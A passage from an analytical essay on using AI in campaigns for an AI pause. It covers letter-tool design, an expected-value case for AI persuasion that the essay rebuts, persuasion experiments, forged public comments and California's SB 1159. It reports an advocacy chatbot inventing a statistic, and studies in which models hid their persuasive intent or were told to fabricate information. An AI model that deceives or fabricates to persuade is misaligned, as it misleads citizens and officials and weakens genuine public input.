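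Bonta settled the case on 21 September. The Los Angeles Times' *California deal on Paramount-Warner Bros. merger spurs frustration, questions about political pressure* (2026) describes pressure to settle from Governor Gavin Newsom and other California leaders, as well as Ellison's threat to leave the state. It is unclear whether the letters made any difference.

### A letter tool for a restraint group

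Suppose a restraint group funded by donations builds a free AI tool for writing to MPs about a pause. Although the group has no client to please, it could be tempted in much the same way as Neighbors for Strong Communities because it has a cause to advance. Whether it meets the four conditions depends on how it designs the tool.

The tool should ask the supporter what worries her and draft only from her answer. Some existing tools without automatic drafting come close to this. Witte's contact page for German voters invites people to write their own question to a politician and offers a text tool if they are short of time. PauseAI's *Email Builder* makes users replace placeholders by hand and encourages them to explain why they care.

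PauseAI's experimental AI writer is riskier because the fields it can fill in by itself include one for prior interactions with the recipient. A wrong guess could lead a volunteer to thank an MP for a meeting that never took place, so it would be safer to leave that field empty.

A tool can also be so quick that the user contributes almost nothing. ControlAI says that generating an email to an MP takes less than a minute. With the Center for AI Safety's tool, a supporter needs to do little more than choose topics, though she can edit the message before sending it. Neither tool necessarily uses AI, and both may serve honest supporters well. But if the hypothetical tool showed supporters a finished letter before they had written anything, many would probably send it unread. The tool would then meet the modifiability condition as Kunst and colleagues word it, but would not achieve the condition's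 purpose.

PauseAI says its experimental writing tool would write to Donald Trump about the need to speed up AI development if a user asked it to, but that it would probably impose some restrictions in a public version. Such restrictions would be legitimate. Kelly was right that an advocacy group may take a clear position, and a restraint group has no duty to write letters for its opponents. It can tell them it won't and give them their MP's address, but it must not turn their objections into a letter for a pause. If it has turned away users who don't support a pause, it also should not announce that nearly all its users do.

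The group could divide each letter into the supporter's own reasons, written with AI help if she wants it, and a short statement of factual evidence under the group's name, with sources she can open. The statement would be identical in every letter, so the MP's staff could see where it came from and check it once. Having AI rephrase the evidence in each supporter's voice would defeat this purpose by hiding the coordination. Fixed text does go out of date, however, as PauseAI warns about its email template.

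Every extra question will put off some people, including those AI assistance is supposed to help. Kunst and colleagues similarly warn that rules slowing the sending of AI text could burden non-native speakers and people with literacy or communication difficulties. The tool should therefore require an opinion but not much typing. A supporter could dictate in Polish, receive an English letter and hear it read back in Polish before she approves it. The letter doesn't have to be eloquent, and two rough sentences from a nurse about her ward may be worth more than a page of polished argument. PauseAI US, which says it has held 194 meetings with lawmakers and driven more than 5,000 calls and emails, trusts in "constituents speaking plainly and directly".

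**Source and funding.** Before the supporter approves her letter, the tool should show her the group's name, its main donors and the instructions the group gave the AI. This would satisfy the transparency condition, but that condition protects only participants. The MP could still be unaware that a group had organised the letter. To answer the critics' complaint about hidden organisers, the group also has to name itself in the letter.

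The restraint group could publish its code and prompts so that any campaign, including its opponents', can copy them. Other groups could not copy Samin's chatbot in this way because its prompt is closed. *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that the big AI companies profit from contests fought with AI regardless of who wins. A restraint group that paid such a company for every letter would help fund what it wants to slow down. It could avoid this by running a freely available model on its own computers, and Schneier notes that highly capable models can run on a laptop. But no single group can fully meet the condition on contestability, because even with free software, a rich campaign can spend more on advertising to recruit senders.

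The group should publish an address and the names of the people in charge, and answer complaints, so that someone can be held responsible. It may have to do this voluntarily. Kunst and colleagues propose that a platform should register as a political committee if it drafts or selects the messages, ties users to a central directive on timing and targets, and is paid by a political actor to do so. A group that ran its own tool for its own campaign might not meet the last condition.

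Antell's demand for an audit also raises a privacy problem. To find the letters that went wrong, a group has to keep its drafts, which leaves it with a file of people's names, addresses and political opinions. A reasonable compromise would be to keep drafts for a few weeks with the sender's permission.

Letting participants control the tool may be the hardest requirement for a restraint group to meet. Its staff may want every letter to ask for the same treaty on computing power. Members who can say what they think might ask for job protection or a ban on deepfakes, and some might want a much weaker law than the group does. If the group can't accept such letters, it should run a petition instead.

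## The case that catastrophic stakes justify using AI persuasion

A letter tool that asks supporters for their own reasons, and leaves them free to disagree with the group, builds support slowly. An advocate who expects a catastrophe within a few years may feel that the movement doesn't have time to be so careful. She may think that if AI persuasion could help win a pause in time, a campaign that refuses to use it puts its own good conduct ahead of other people's lives.

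### The argument from stakes

Her reasoning goes roughly as follows.

1. If companies keep developing advanced AI without binding limits, there is a substantial chance of a catastrophe, which could kill everyone.
2. A pause or strict regulation would make this much less likely, but governments will not act without more public support.
3. Time is short.
4. AI persuades people better than human campaigners do, or more cheaply.
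5. A campaign that refuses to use AI therefore makes a pause less likely, which costs lives in expectation.
6. That cost outweighs whatever is wrong with using AI to persuade people, so restraint advocates may use it, and perhaps must.

Restraint groups accept much of this argument. PauseAI claims that AI capabilities double about every six months, and repeats a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that policymakers may not act until there is an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. But a person can believe both claims and still reject steps 4 and 6.

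Step 5 relies on expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. Suppose that *N* people could die, that a pause would lower the chance of catastrophe by *r*, and that using AI adds *a* to the chance of winning a pause. Using AI then saves *N* × *r* × *a* lives in expectation. With eight billion people, a ten-percentage-point reduction in risk and a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of a pause, that comes to 800 lives, and most complaints about a chatbot look minor by comparison.

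The formula leaves out the chance that AI persuasion makes the movement lose a pause it would otherwise have won, for instance because voters find out and stop trusting the movement's advocates. If *b* is that chance, the expected number of lives saved is *N* × *r* × (*a* − *b*). When *b* is larger than *a*, this number is negative, and the eight billion lives at stake become a reason not to use AI. High stakes make the choice of method more important, but they don't show which method is right. The advocate also has to compare *a* with the chance of winning a pause through the next best use of her money, such as advertisements or phone calls, rather than with doing nothing.

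The argument has an open version and a deceptive one. In the open version, a campaign may use AI only if the audience knows that it is hearing from an AI and who runs it, and the AI's claims are accurate. Samin's chatbot comes close to meeting these conditions, except that it invented a figure. The deceptive version also allows bots that pose as people, fake supporters and false claims, provided they work. The deceptive version is a reconstruction of where the premises could lead, and PauseAI, for one, does not share it, since it complains that AI makes covert campaigns harder to detect. But anyone who accepts the first five steps needs a reason to stop at the open version, because none of those steps concerns honesty.

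### AI against debaters and canvassers

Step 4 is the easiest to test. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked with an AI model or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with AI about something non-political, and the table gives each group's effect compared with this group.

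| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research, on issues they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
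| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000, so they had good reason to try. The coached debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The models answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' pace and length, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims also tended to change more minds, whether a person or a model made the claims.

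*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, an earlier and larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, had similar results. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence raised the average shift in opinion from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point on average, so asking for people's age and profession probably makes Samin's bot only slightly more persuasive.

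Most campaigns don't employ debaters, so advertising is a more useful comparison for them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people, in which chatbots persuaded about as well as campaign videos. Newer models did better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. In its first experiment, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video.

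The result was similar on the second issue, the minimum wage, but the evidence was weaker because a technical fault blanked the video and Chen and colleagues had to use an estimate of its effect from their earlier study. On both issues, participants also spent much longer with the chatbot, which wrote about 600 words over seven turns, than with a video, which lasted a minute at most.

### From opinions to actions

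Advocates need people to act as well as agree. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge British adults to sign real petitions. The two experiments involved 14,779 people, and a signature counted only if the participant submitted a name and email address to the petition website. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

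None of the petitions called for a pause in AI. The closest were the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's petition on the risk of nuclear war and a petition against facial recognition from the civil liberties group Liberty. Results in the first experiment were fairly consistent across its eight causes, which gives some reason to expect that a petition for a pause would gain signatures too.

The second experiment shows roughly how much effect a campaign would lose by being more scrupulous. The most effective instruction let the model choose among several techniques, including stirring up moral outrage, leading people to imagine regretting their inaction, and drawing them through a series of increasingly specific commitments. This raised signing by 23.7 points. Telling the model to give people facts about the issue raised it by 16.2 points, so a restraint group that used only that method might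 keep about two thirds of the effect. Even this was not open argument, because the researchers had told every persuading model to hide its persuasive intent.

AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a company that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant could give away part of a £1 bonus, and those who had talked with AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked with a canvasser. But giving up part of a small bonus is easier than ringing an MP every month. When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable.

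### The cost in accuracy

The open version of the argument permits only accurate claims, but in the *Science* experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Automated checks rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate overall. A 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62 per cent of the time when instructed to supply information, and 78 per cent of the time under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that if a campaigner combined every method that increased persuasion, the average shift would rise to 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. Each conversation would contain about 22 checkable claims, of which 30 per cent, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition.

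Listeners can't be relied on to notice false claims. In the comparison with expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". A restraint group therefore has to check its bot's claims itself. User ratings like the ones Samin published may show that people changed their minds, but they don't show whether false claims were the reason.

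Persuasion and accuracy don't always conflict. In the *Science* project, training models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations made their claims about five percentage points more accurate and did not significantly change how well they persuaded. A restraint group could pick a relatively accurate model, restrict it to a list of facts that staff have checked, and accept shorter answers. Even if these limits removed the bot's whole advantage and left it no more persuasive than the slowed-down models, it would still be about as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and it could talk with thousands of people at once.

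These experiments give little support to the deceptive version. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model told to use fabricated information persuaded people no better than the same model given the ordinary instruction to use facts. This was a weak test, because the order to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. It also didn't cover inventing supporters, which misleads people about how many others agree rather than about the facts.

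Many arguments for a pause are forecasts, and no fact-checker can settle today whether advanced AI will kill everyone. A bot that persuades by piling up checkable claims will therefore cite surveys of researchers and quotations from papers instead. The 69 per cent figure that Samin's bot invented was such a claim, and it could seriously harm a campaign because any journalist can check it.

### Reaching people outside a paid survey

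In all these experiments, researchers paid people to sit through the conversation. A campaign has to find listeners first, and most people have little interest in discussing computing power with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues therefore separated persuasion into two steps, in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts it. After simulating the cost of both steps, they estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods.

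At those prices, a million-dollar campaign would persuade between 13,500 and 21,000 people through chatbots, or 10,000 through ordinary methods. The newer models should lower the cost further if finding people to talk to them is no harder than before. But Chen and colleagues judged that ordinary methods were much easier to scale up. A large campaign may run out of people willing to talk to its chatbot long before it runs out of people who will see an advertisement.

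Reach may matter more than persuasiveness. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that a widely seen message often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than a typical one, while a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than average. If a chatbot wins over one person in five and holds 10,000 conversations, it gains 2,000 supporters. A short video that wins over only one viewer in 200 gains 5,000 if a million people watch it. An advocate with a month to work might do better to get onto a popular podcast than to improve her chatbot.

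The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people whose opinions they had tried to change five to ten months earlier, and 2,782 of them answered. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up (publicly record its plan beforehand), but the drop is too large to dismiss. It is consistent with *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, in which Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect durable change in public opinion to remain difficult at scale even if AI is everywhere.

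A law imposing a pause would have to stay in force for years, through elections and complaints from everyone it inconveniences, but most of the opinion change that helped pass it would be gone within a year. A majority that lasts only for the week of the vote, which an advocate might consider enough, would therefore be a poor basis for a pause. Repeated conversations might keep people persuaded, but the experiments did not test that.

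### Where majorities already agree

The polls that advocates quote suggest that restraint already has plenty of public support, contrary to the assumption in step 2. According to PauseAI, 64 per cent of Americans want companies either to wait for proof that superhuman AI is safe and controllable or never to build it, and 73 per cent support robust regulation. PauseAI also cites a 2023 YouGov poll of the British public in which 74 per cent agreed that "preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities" should be a priority and 60 per cent supported a global treaty to ban AI more intelligent than humans.

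These figures need some care. PauseAI doesn't say who paid for the polls, give the full questions, or name the pollster for the American figures. The 64 per cent combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who would accept it after proof of safety, and companies could tell the second group that the companies' own tests are that proof. "Robust" regulation might mean a pause or a yearly audit. The British poll is also three years old, a long time in this field.

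None of the wording PauseAI quotes mentions a treaty's drawbacks. People who want a treaty in the abstract may hesitate when they hear that it would delay a cancer drug or let another country get ahead. Opponents of regulation will raise these drawbacks, so advocates may have to work hard just to keep the majority they have.

Still, if about two thirds of the public already agrees, most people who talk to a persuasive bot won't need persuading. AI's advantage over human persuaders was also smaller among people who already agreed. It was 3.7 points at the 75th percentile of initial agreement, compared with 8.7 at the 25th, though people who already agree have less room to increase their agreement.

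Mobilising supporters looks more promising. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, and behaviour mainly among those who did. A restraint group could use an openly labelled bot to help people who already want a pause to sign a petition or attend a meeting. This is easier to defend than mass conversion because the signatures would represent views people already held, though they might make those views look stronger than they are.

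If large majorities have favoured limits since 2023 and governments still haven't imposed a pause, public opinion may not be the main obstacle. Other obstacles could be that industry has better access to officials and that few voters choose a candidate because of AI. ControlAI addressed the first of these by briefing lawmakers, without using an AI persuader. The less public opinion is the obstacle, the smaller *a* becomes in the expected-value formula, and the less a campaign loses by not using AI.

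### Secrecy, rival emergencies and mistaken estimates

Even if a bot attracted many users and persuaded them, step 6 would still need defending, and the publicity test is one way to examine it. Suppose PauseAI opened a chatbot with a page explaining that it is a machine, that PauseAI runs it to win support for a pause, and that anyone can read its instructions. People could still talk with it and change their minds. In one of Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments, chatbots that identified themselves as AI were as persuasive as those that claimed to be human. But that experiment was about immigration, and a chatbot that warns people about AI may be less persuasive if it discloses that it is AI.

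Deceptive AI persuasion would fail if the campaign announced it. In a campaign for a pause, it would deceive the citizens whose approval is supposed to justify the law. That differs from the wartime deception a defender might compare it to, in which governments deceive the enemy and citizens approve. The defender could also argue that citizens would be grateful afterwards, which might be true if they could see the catastrophe they had avoided. But a successful pause would leave them no such evidence, so they would have to take the word of someone who had already lied to them.

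People with other causes can make the same argument. An animal rights campaigner can count billions of animals among the lives at stake, and an opponent of abortion can count every abortion as a death. Opponents of AI regulation can use it too. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent even one per cent of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. If the expected number of lives saved justifies deceiving people to win a pause, the same reasoning also justifies deceiving them to prevent one.

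A defender can answer that only a real emergency gives anyone this permission, and that the other groups are mistaken. Samin made a similar point when a reader asked about automated persuasion against vaccines. He thought his method depends on being right. The experiments make this hard to believe. In the studies by Chen and colleagues, chatbots moved people both for and against the same policies, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite work in which AI talked people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. In practice, anyone who feels sure of their view will be able to use a rule that permits deception only by people who are right.

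Among people who feel sure, the most alarmed will tend to act first. Suppose 20 groups independently estimate some danger, and each has a five per cent chance of exaggerating it wildly. The chance that at least one does so is about 64 per cent. If any group may deceive the public based on its own estimate, the public will probably face a campaign of lies about a nonexistent danger. Open persuasion carries less of this risk because other people can inspect the alarmed group's reasons and reject them. Everyone could be allowed to persuade openly without contradiction, though this doesn't settle who would gain most from it.

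Restraint advocates may be mistaken, but that possibility hardly affects the expected-value argument. If a pause would lower the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point instead of ten points, the 800 lives in the example become eight, and eight lives still seem to outweigh a few lies. Because the argument justifies deception at almost any probability above zero, people who use it have little reason to find out what the probability is. The argument also leaves out the losses from an unnecessary pause, which stay the same however small the danger turns out to be.

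Advocates often point out that extinction is permanent, while a government can lift a pause. This is a good reason to support a pause under uncertainty. But a government will lift a needless pause only if people can discover that it is needless, and a campaign that has filled the debate with false claims and fake citizens makes that harder. An advocate who had used AI openly could publish her new estimate and explain why she changed her mind, but one who had used it to deceive would first have to admit the deception, so she would have a strong reason to keep quiet while the pause continued.

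## What officials can learn from machine-written comments

A letter to an official may contain an argument, a story from the sender's life, and evidence that one more person holds a view. The official can check the argument even if a machine wrote it, but she has to take the sender's word for the story. The letter is evidence of another person's view only if the person named on it exists and meant to send it, which officials had trouble confirming even before language models could write letters.

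### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted on two rules meant to move buyers from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, manufacturers would have paid a fee on each gas appliance they sold and had a target of 90 per cent electric sales by 2036. The agency estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives.

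Southern California's air board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing proposed pollution rules. The Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform" (*Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*, 2026). The board rejected the rules seven to five and sent them back to a committee.

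The emails made the agency's staff suspicious. Several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, and one thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders, and five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about the messages sent in their names.

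Five replies prove very little, because the number of people among the 172 who never agreed to write could be anywhere from three to 170. Even if the five were a random sample of everyone named, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of unauthorised emails would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. The sample probably wasn't random, because someone who discovers a forged letter in her name may be keen to complain, or may mistake the agency's puzzling query for spam and delete it.

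The agency told Takemura that it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch. Associations of Californian local governments were less careful. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI and public comment, quotes them as writing that "many" of the people contacted were unaware of the messages, when the number was three.

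### The campaign's own account

AI may not have written any of the emails. After the story appeared, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the Los Angeles Times that AI had not written them, although clients were using the company's AI writing tool in other campaigns. Wilkins notes in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that CiviClick advertises an automatic message generator with "unlimited subject lines and message bodies", but that isn't evidence that this client used it. Clevinger cited confidentiality agreements when the newspaper asked how CiviClick had produced the comments and found the people.

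Clevinger had earlier described contacting more than half a million people in the region from CiviClick's database. If each email came from a different person on that list, about 4 per cent of those contacted responded, so the campaign could have reached its total without forging anything. He also suggested that the people who denied writing had forgotten about it nearly a year later. That may be true, but it would also weaken the emails as evidence, because people probably don't care much about an opinion they forget sending to a regulator.

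Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who ran the campaign, says it educated residents about costs the agency had failed to explain and made it easy for them to respond. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's question about who paid.

It is unclear whether the emails changed any votes, and nobody has shown that a board member changed sides. Klink claimed in a sponsored magazine article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", and agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. But Klink sells campaigns, so he has a reason to claim credit, and the board had other reasons to vote no. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints an earlier version of the newspaper's story, reports that a federal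 prosecutor had threatened to challenge any penalty on gas appliances in court. About 250 people joined the board's meeting, and many of the opponents there worried about the cost. Still, one changed vote would have produced a tie, so even a slight influence could have mattered.

An investigation might settle some of this. Twenty-two state and local officials asked for one in a letter to four district attorneys and Attorney General Rob Bonta, who later received the Neighbors for Strong Communities letters. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a reprinted press release from the environmental group Sierra Club, describes their request. Nobody had opened a formal investigation by mid-March 2026, according to Takemura, and the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*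 (2026) was still calling for one on 1 April. Outsiders can't tell who paid or how many of the senders agreed to write unless someone with legal powers obtains CiviClick's records.

Clearer evidence of forgery exists elsewhere, though on a smaller scale. In the San Francisco Bay Area, at least ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written emails sent in their names through a different platform, Speak4, to oppose air-quality rules. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to constituents who had apparently used CiviClick to support a gas pipeline, but the constituents had no idea what the commissioners were talking about.

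None of these campaigns was about AI. A restraint group whose members send their own letters would avoid forged names. The danger is greater if the group pays a vendor to deliver a certain number of comments. Klink recalled CiviClick telling him, "these are the results that we guarantee", and a vendor that has promised a number has a reason to reach it somehow.

### Forgery on both sides of the net neutrality debate

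Vendors fabricated huge numbers of comments in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was considering repealing its net neutrality rules. These rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments the FCC received were fake, according to Arbel's *New York Attorney General* (2021), an Associated Press account of the attorney general's report.

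The industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC, at about 50 cents each. It hired firms to collect comments from consumers in exchange for prizes such as gift cards. The firms instead made up responses and attached real people's names without their consent, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). One firm took its names from a data breach. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, but concluded that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs.

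Three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, and three more agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023, as Insurance Journal (2023) reports. These penalties total more than the campaign cost, but they fell on the vendors, not the group that hired them.

There were even more fakes on the other side. A 19-year-old college student in California used software to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under false names, and another 1.6 million fake comments in favour came from a source that the attorney general could not identify. The student did this without a language model or an industry budget. A single enthusiastic supporter of a restraint group could do the same, and officials might blame the whole movement for the fakes.

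Fake comments can also be useful to an official who doesn't believe them. Internal documents from the broadband campaign describe giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. If he already favoured it, he could point to the large number of comments whether or not they reflected public opinion. An official in that position has little reason to check whether the comments are genuine.

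### Letters from GPT-3

Officials who want to check whether a person wrote a comment can't rely on the writing. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists then at Cornell University, tested this in 2020 with GPT-3, a much weaker language model than today's. They sent more than 7,000 American state legislators 32,000 emails about guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Undergraduates wrote half of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the rest, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*.

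Kreps and Kriner compared how often legislators replied. Their Brookings summary, *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, reports a difference of just 2 per cent overall and none on three of the six issues. They concluded that legislators were potentially susceptible to misuse of the technology.

A reply is only a rough sign that a letter had influence, because an office may answer all its mail politely without believing or counting any of it. The legislators had little reason in 2020 to suspect that a letter was machine-written, since ChatGPT did not yet exist. Officials now know that any letter could be, and *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) sets out to study how this awareness changes political communication. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily machine-written letters could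 pass as human-written in 2020 than of how officials treat them today.

### How much one letter is worth

An official who can't pick out the fakes can still adjust for them if she knows roughly how common they are. Suppose 70 per cent of genuine letters will oppose a rule if the public opposes it, and 30 per cent will if the public supports it. With no fakes, a letter is 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 times as likely to oppose the rule when the public opposes it as when the public supports it. If she at first thought both possibilities equally likely, one opposing letter should make her 70 per cent confident that the public is opposed.

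Now suppose that 90 per cent of all the mail is counterfeit opposition. She knows this, but she can't tell which letters are counterfeit. A letter picked at random may oppose the rule because it is fake or because it is one of the genuine opposing letters, so the chance that it opposes the rule is:

- 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97 if the public opposes the rule
- 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93 if the public supports the rule

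The ratio falls to 0.97 / 0.93, or about 1.04, so one opposing letter should now make her only 51 per cent confident that the public opposes the rule. A supporting letter is as strong evidence as before because nobody is faking those. The chance that a letter is supportive is 0.07 if the public supports the rule and 0.03 if the public opposes it, so the ratio is still 2.33 to 1.

| Share of all mail that is counterfeit opposition | Weight of one opposing letter | Opposing letters needed to equal one from wholly genuine mail |
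|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 to 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.97 to 1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.31 to 1 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 1.04 to 1 | 20 |

A side that fakes comments therefore reduces the influence of its own real supporters. If a restraint group filled an MP's inbox with messages from invented constituents and she found out, real constituents who wrote to her in support of a pause would lose most of their influence, while those who wrote against it would lose none.

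This result assumes that only one side fakes letters, that the official knows how many are fake, that the genuine letters are independent of one another, and that the amount of faking doesn't depend on what the public thinks. Genuine letters often aren't independent, because campaigns prompt people to write. The amount of faking may also depend on public opinion. If campaigners fake more letters when they can't find real supporters, a large number of fakes is a sign that the public disagrees with them.

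When both sides submit fake comments, each side's comments become weaker evidence of public opinion. If the same 70 and 30 per cent applied to the roughly 4 million genuine comments on net neutrality, a comment against the rules would have had a weight of about 1.17 to 1 and a comment in favour about 1.16 to 1, so the FCC could have learned more from a modest opinion poll.

The most important assumption is that the official knows about the fakes. If she believes all her mail is genuine, she will give each fake a weight of 2.33, and the campaign will mislead her badly. Faking comments can therefore work until somebody notices. The newspaper's story about the gas heater emails appeared eight months after the board voted, too late to affect how the board weighed them. But the story may lead the board to distrust the next large batch, even if real people wrote every one.

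Suspicion of fake letters reduces a genuine letter's weight as much as actual fakes do. If officials wrongly believe that half of their mail is fake support for a pause, the weight of a genuine letter for a pause drops to 1.31 to 1, even though the restraint group has done nothing wrong. An opponent could create this suspicion by sending clumsy fakes in the group's name.

### California's law on machine-written comments

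Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, introduced a bill, SB 1159, the day after the newspaper published its story. He said AI-generated comments and requests were already overwhelming small local governments, according to KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no votes against the bill in either chamber's final vote, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026.

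Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems do not count as "persons" or "members of the public" for the purposes of several laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. Nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person submitted something to a government agency. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) summarizes these provisions as a rule that public comments at local meetings must come from real people and not from AI bots. But the final text still lets people use AI for their own submissions, including to write them, if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

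A restraint advocate probably stays within the law if she has AI draft a comment about data centres and sends it to her city council, but probably breaks it if her software files a new comment with every council in the state each week. How the law applies to a thousand members who each send one letter through a restraint group's tool is less certain. The exception depends on how many comments each person sends, so it seems to protect these members, provided each really agreed to send the letter.

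The law may not cover the case that prompted it. If Clevinger is right that AI did not write the gas heater emails, anyone who attached names to them without consent may not have broken a rule about using AI, although they may have broken fraud or identity theft laws. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also pointed out that no California agency was treating AI systems as people, so the bill's effect was not entirely clear.

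Detection is another weakness. The law lets agencies use the verification tools that California requires AI companies to provide, but those tools depend on hidden marks in AI-generated content. The National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) lists images, video and audio as the content that companies must mark, but not text, so an emailed comment may contain no mark for the tools to find.

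Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because officials would have no clear way to decide who was human. Officials might have to question people about their identity, although California lets people comment at local meetings under an alias. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare a real person an AI and leave her comment out of the record. The committee's amendments protected people who use AI to write for themselves but gave officials no test for telling those people from bots.

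### What verification costs real constituents

Officials can also check the sender instead of the text. The air-quality agency in Southern California examined the emails' language patterns and metadata before it contacted people, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. The agency is now considering a secure portal and human verification for every submission. After the net neutrality affair, New York's attorney general recommended that agencies block automated bulk submissions and hold advocacy groups and their vendors responsible for comments they submit for other people. The second measure adds little work for constituents, because the campaign has to keep the evidence of consent.

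Other checks put a burden on commenters. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, told Planning Magazine that online comments had opened the process to people with caring duties, shift work or disabilities. Some of them may give up if an agency demands identity documents, or fear that it will leak their data. Hickler prefers a small check, such as asking for a ZIP code. A real resident can easily provide one, but so can a vendor with a list of real names and addresses. Nader Afzalan, who studies technology and community feedback at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that agencies could verify people first and then let them comment anonymously. That would protect them from their neighbours, though they would still have to trust the agency with their names.

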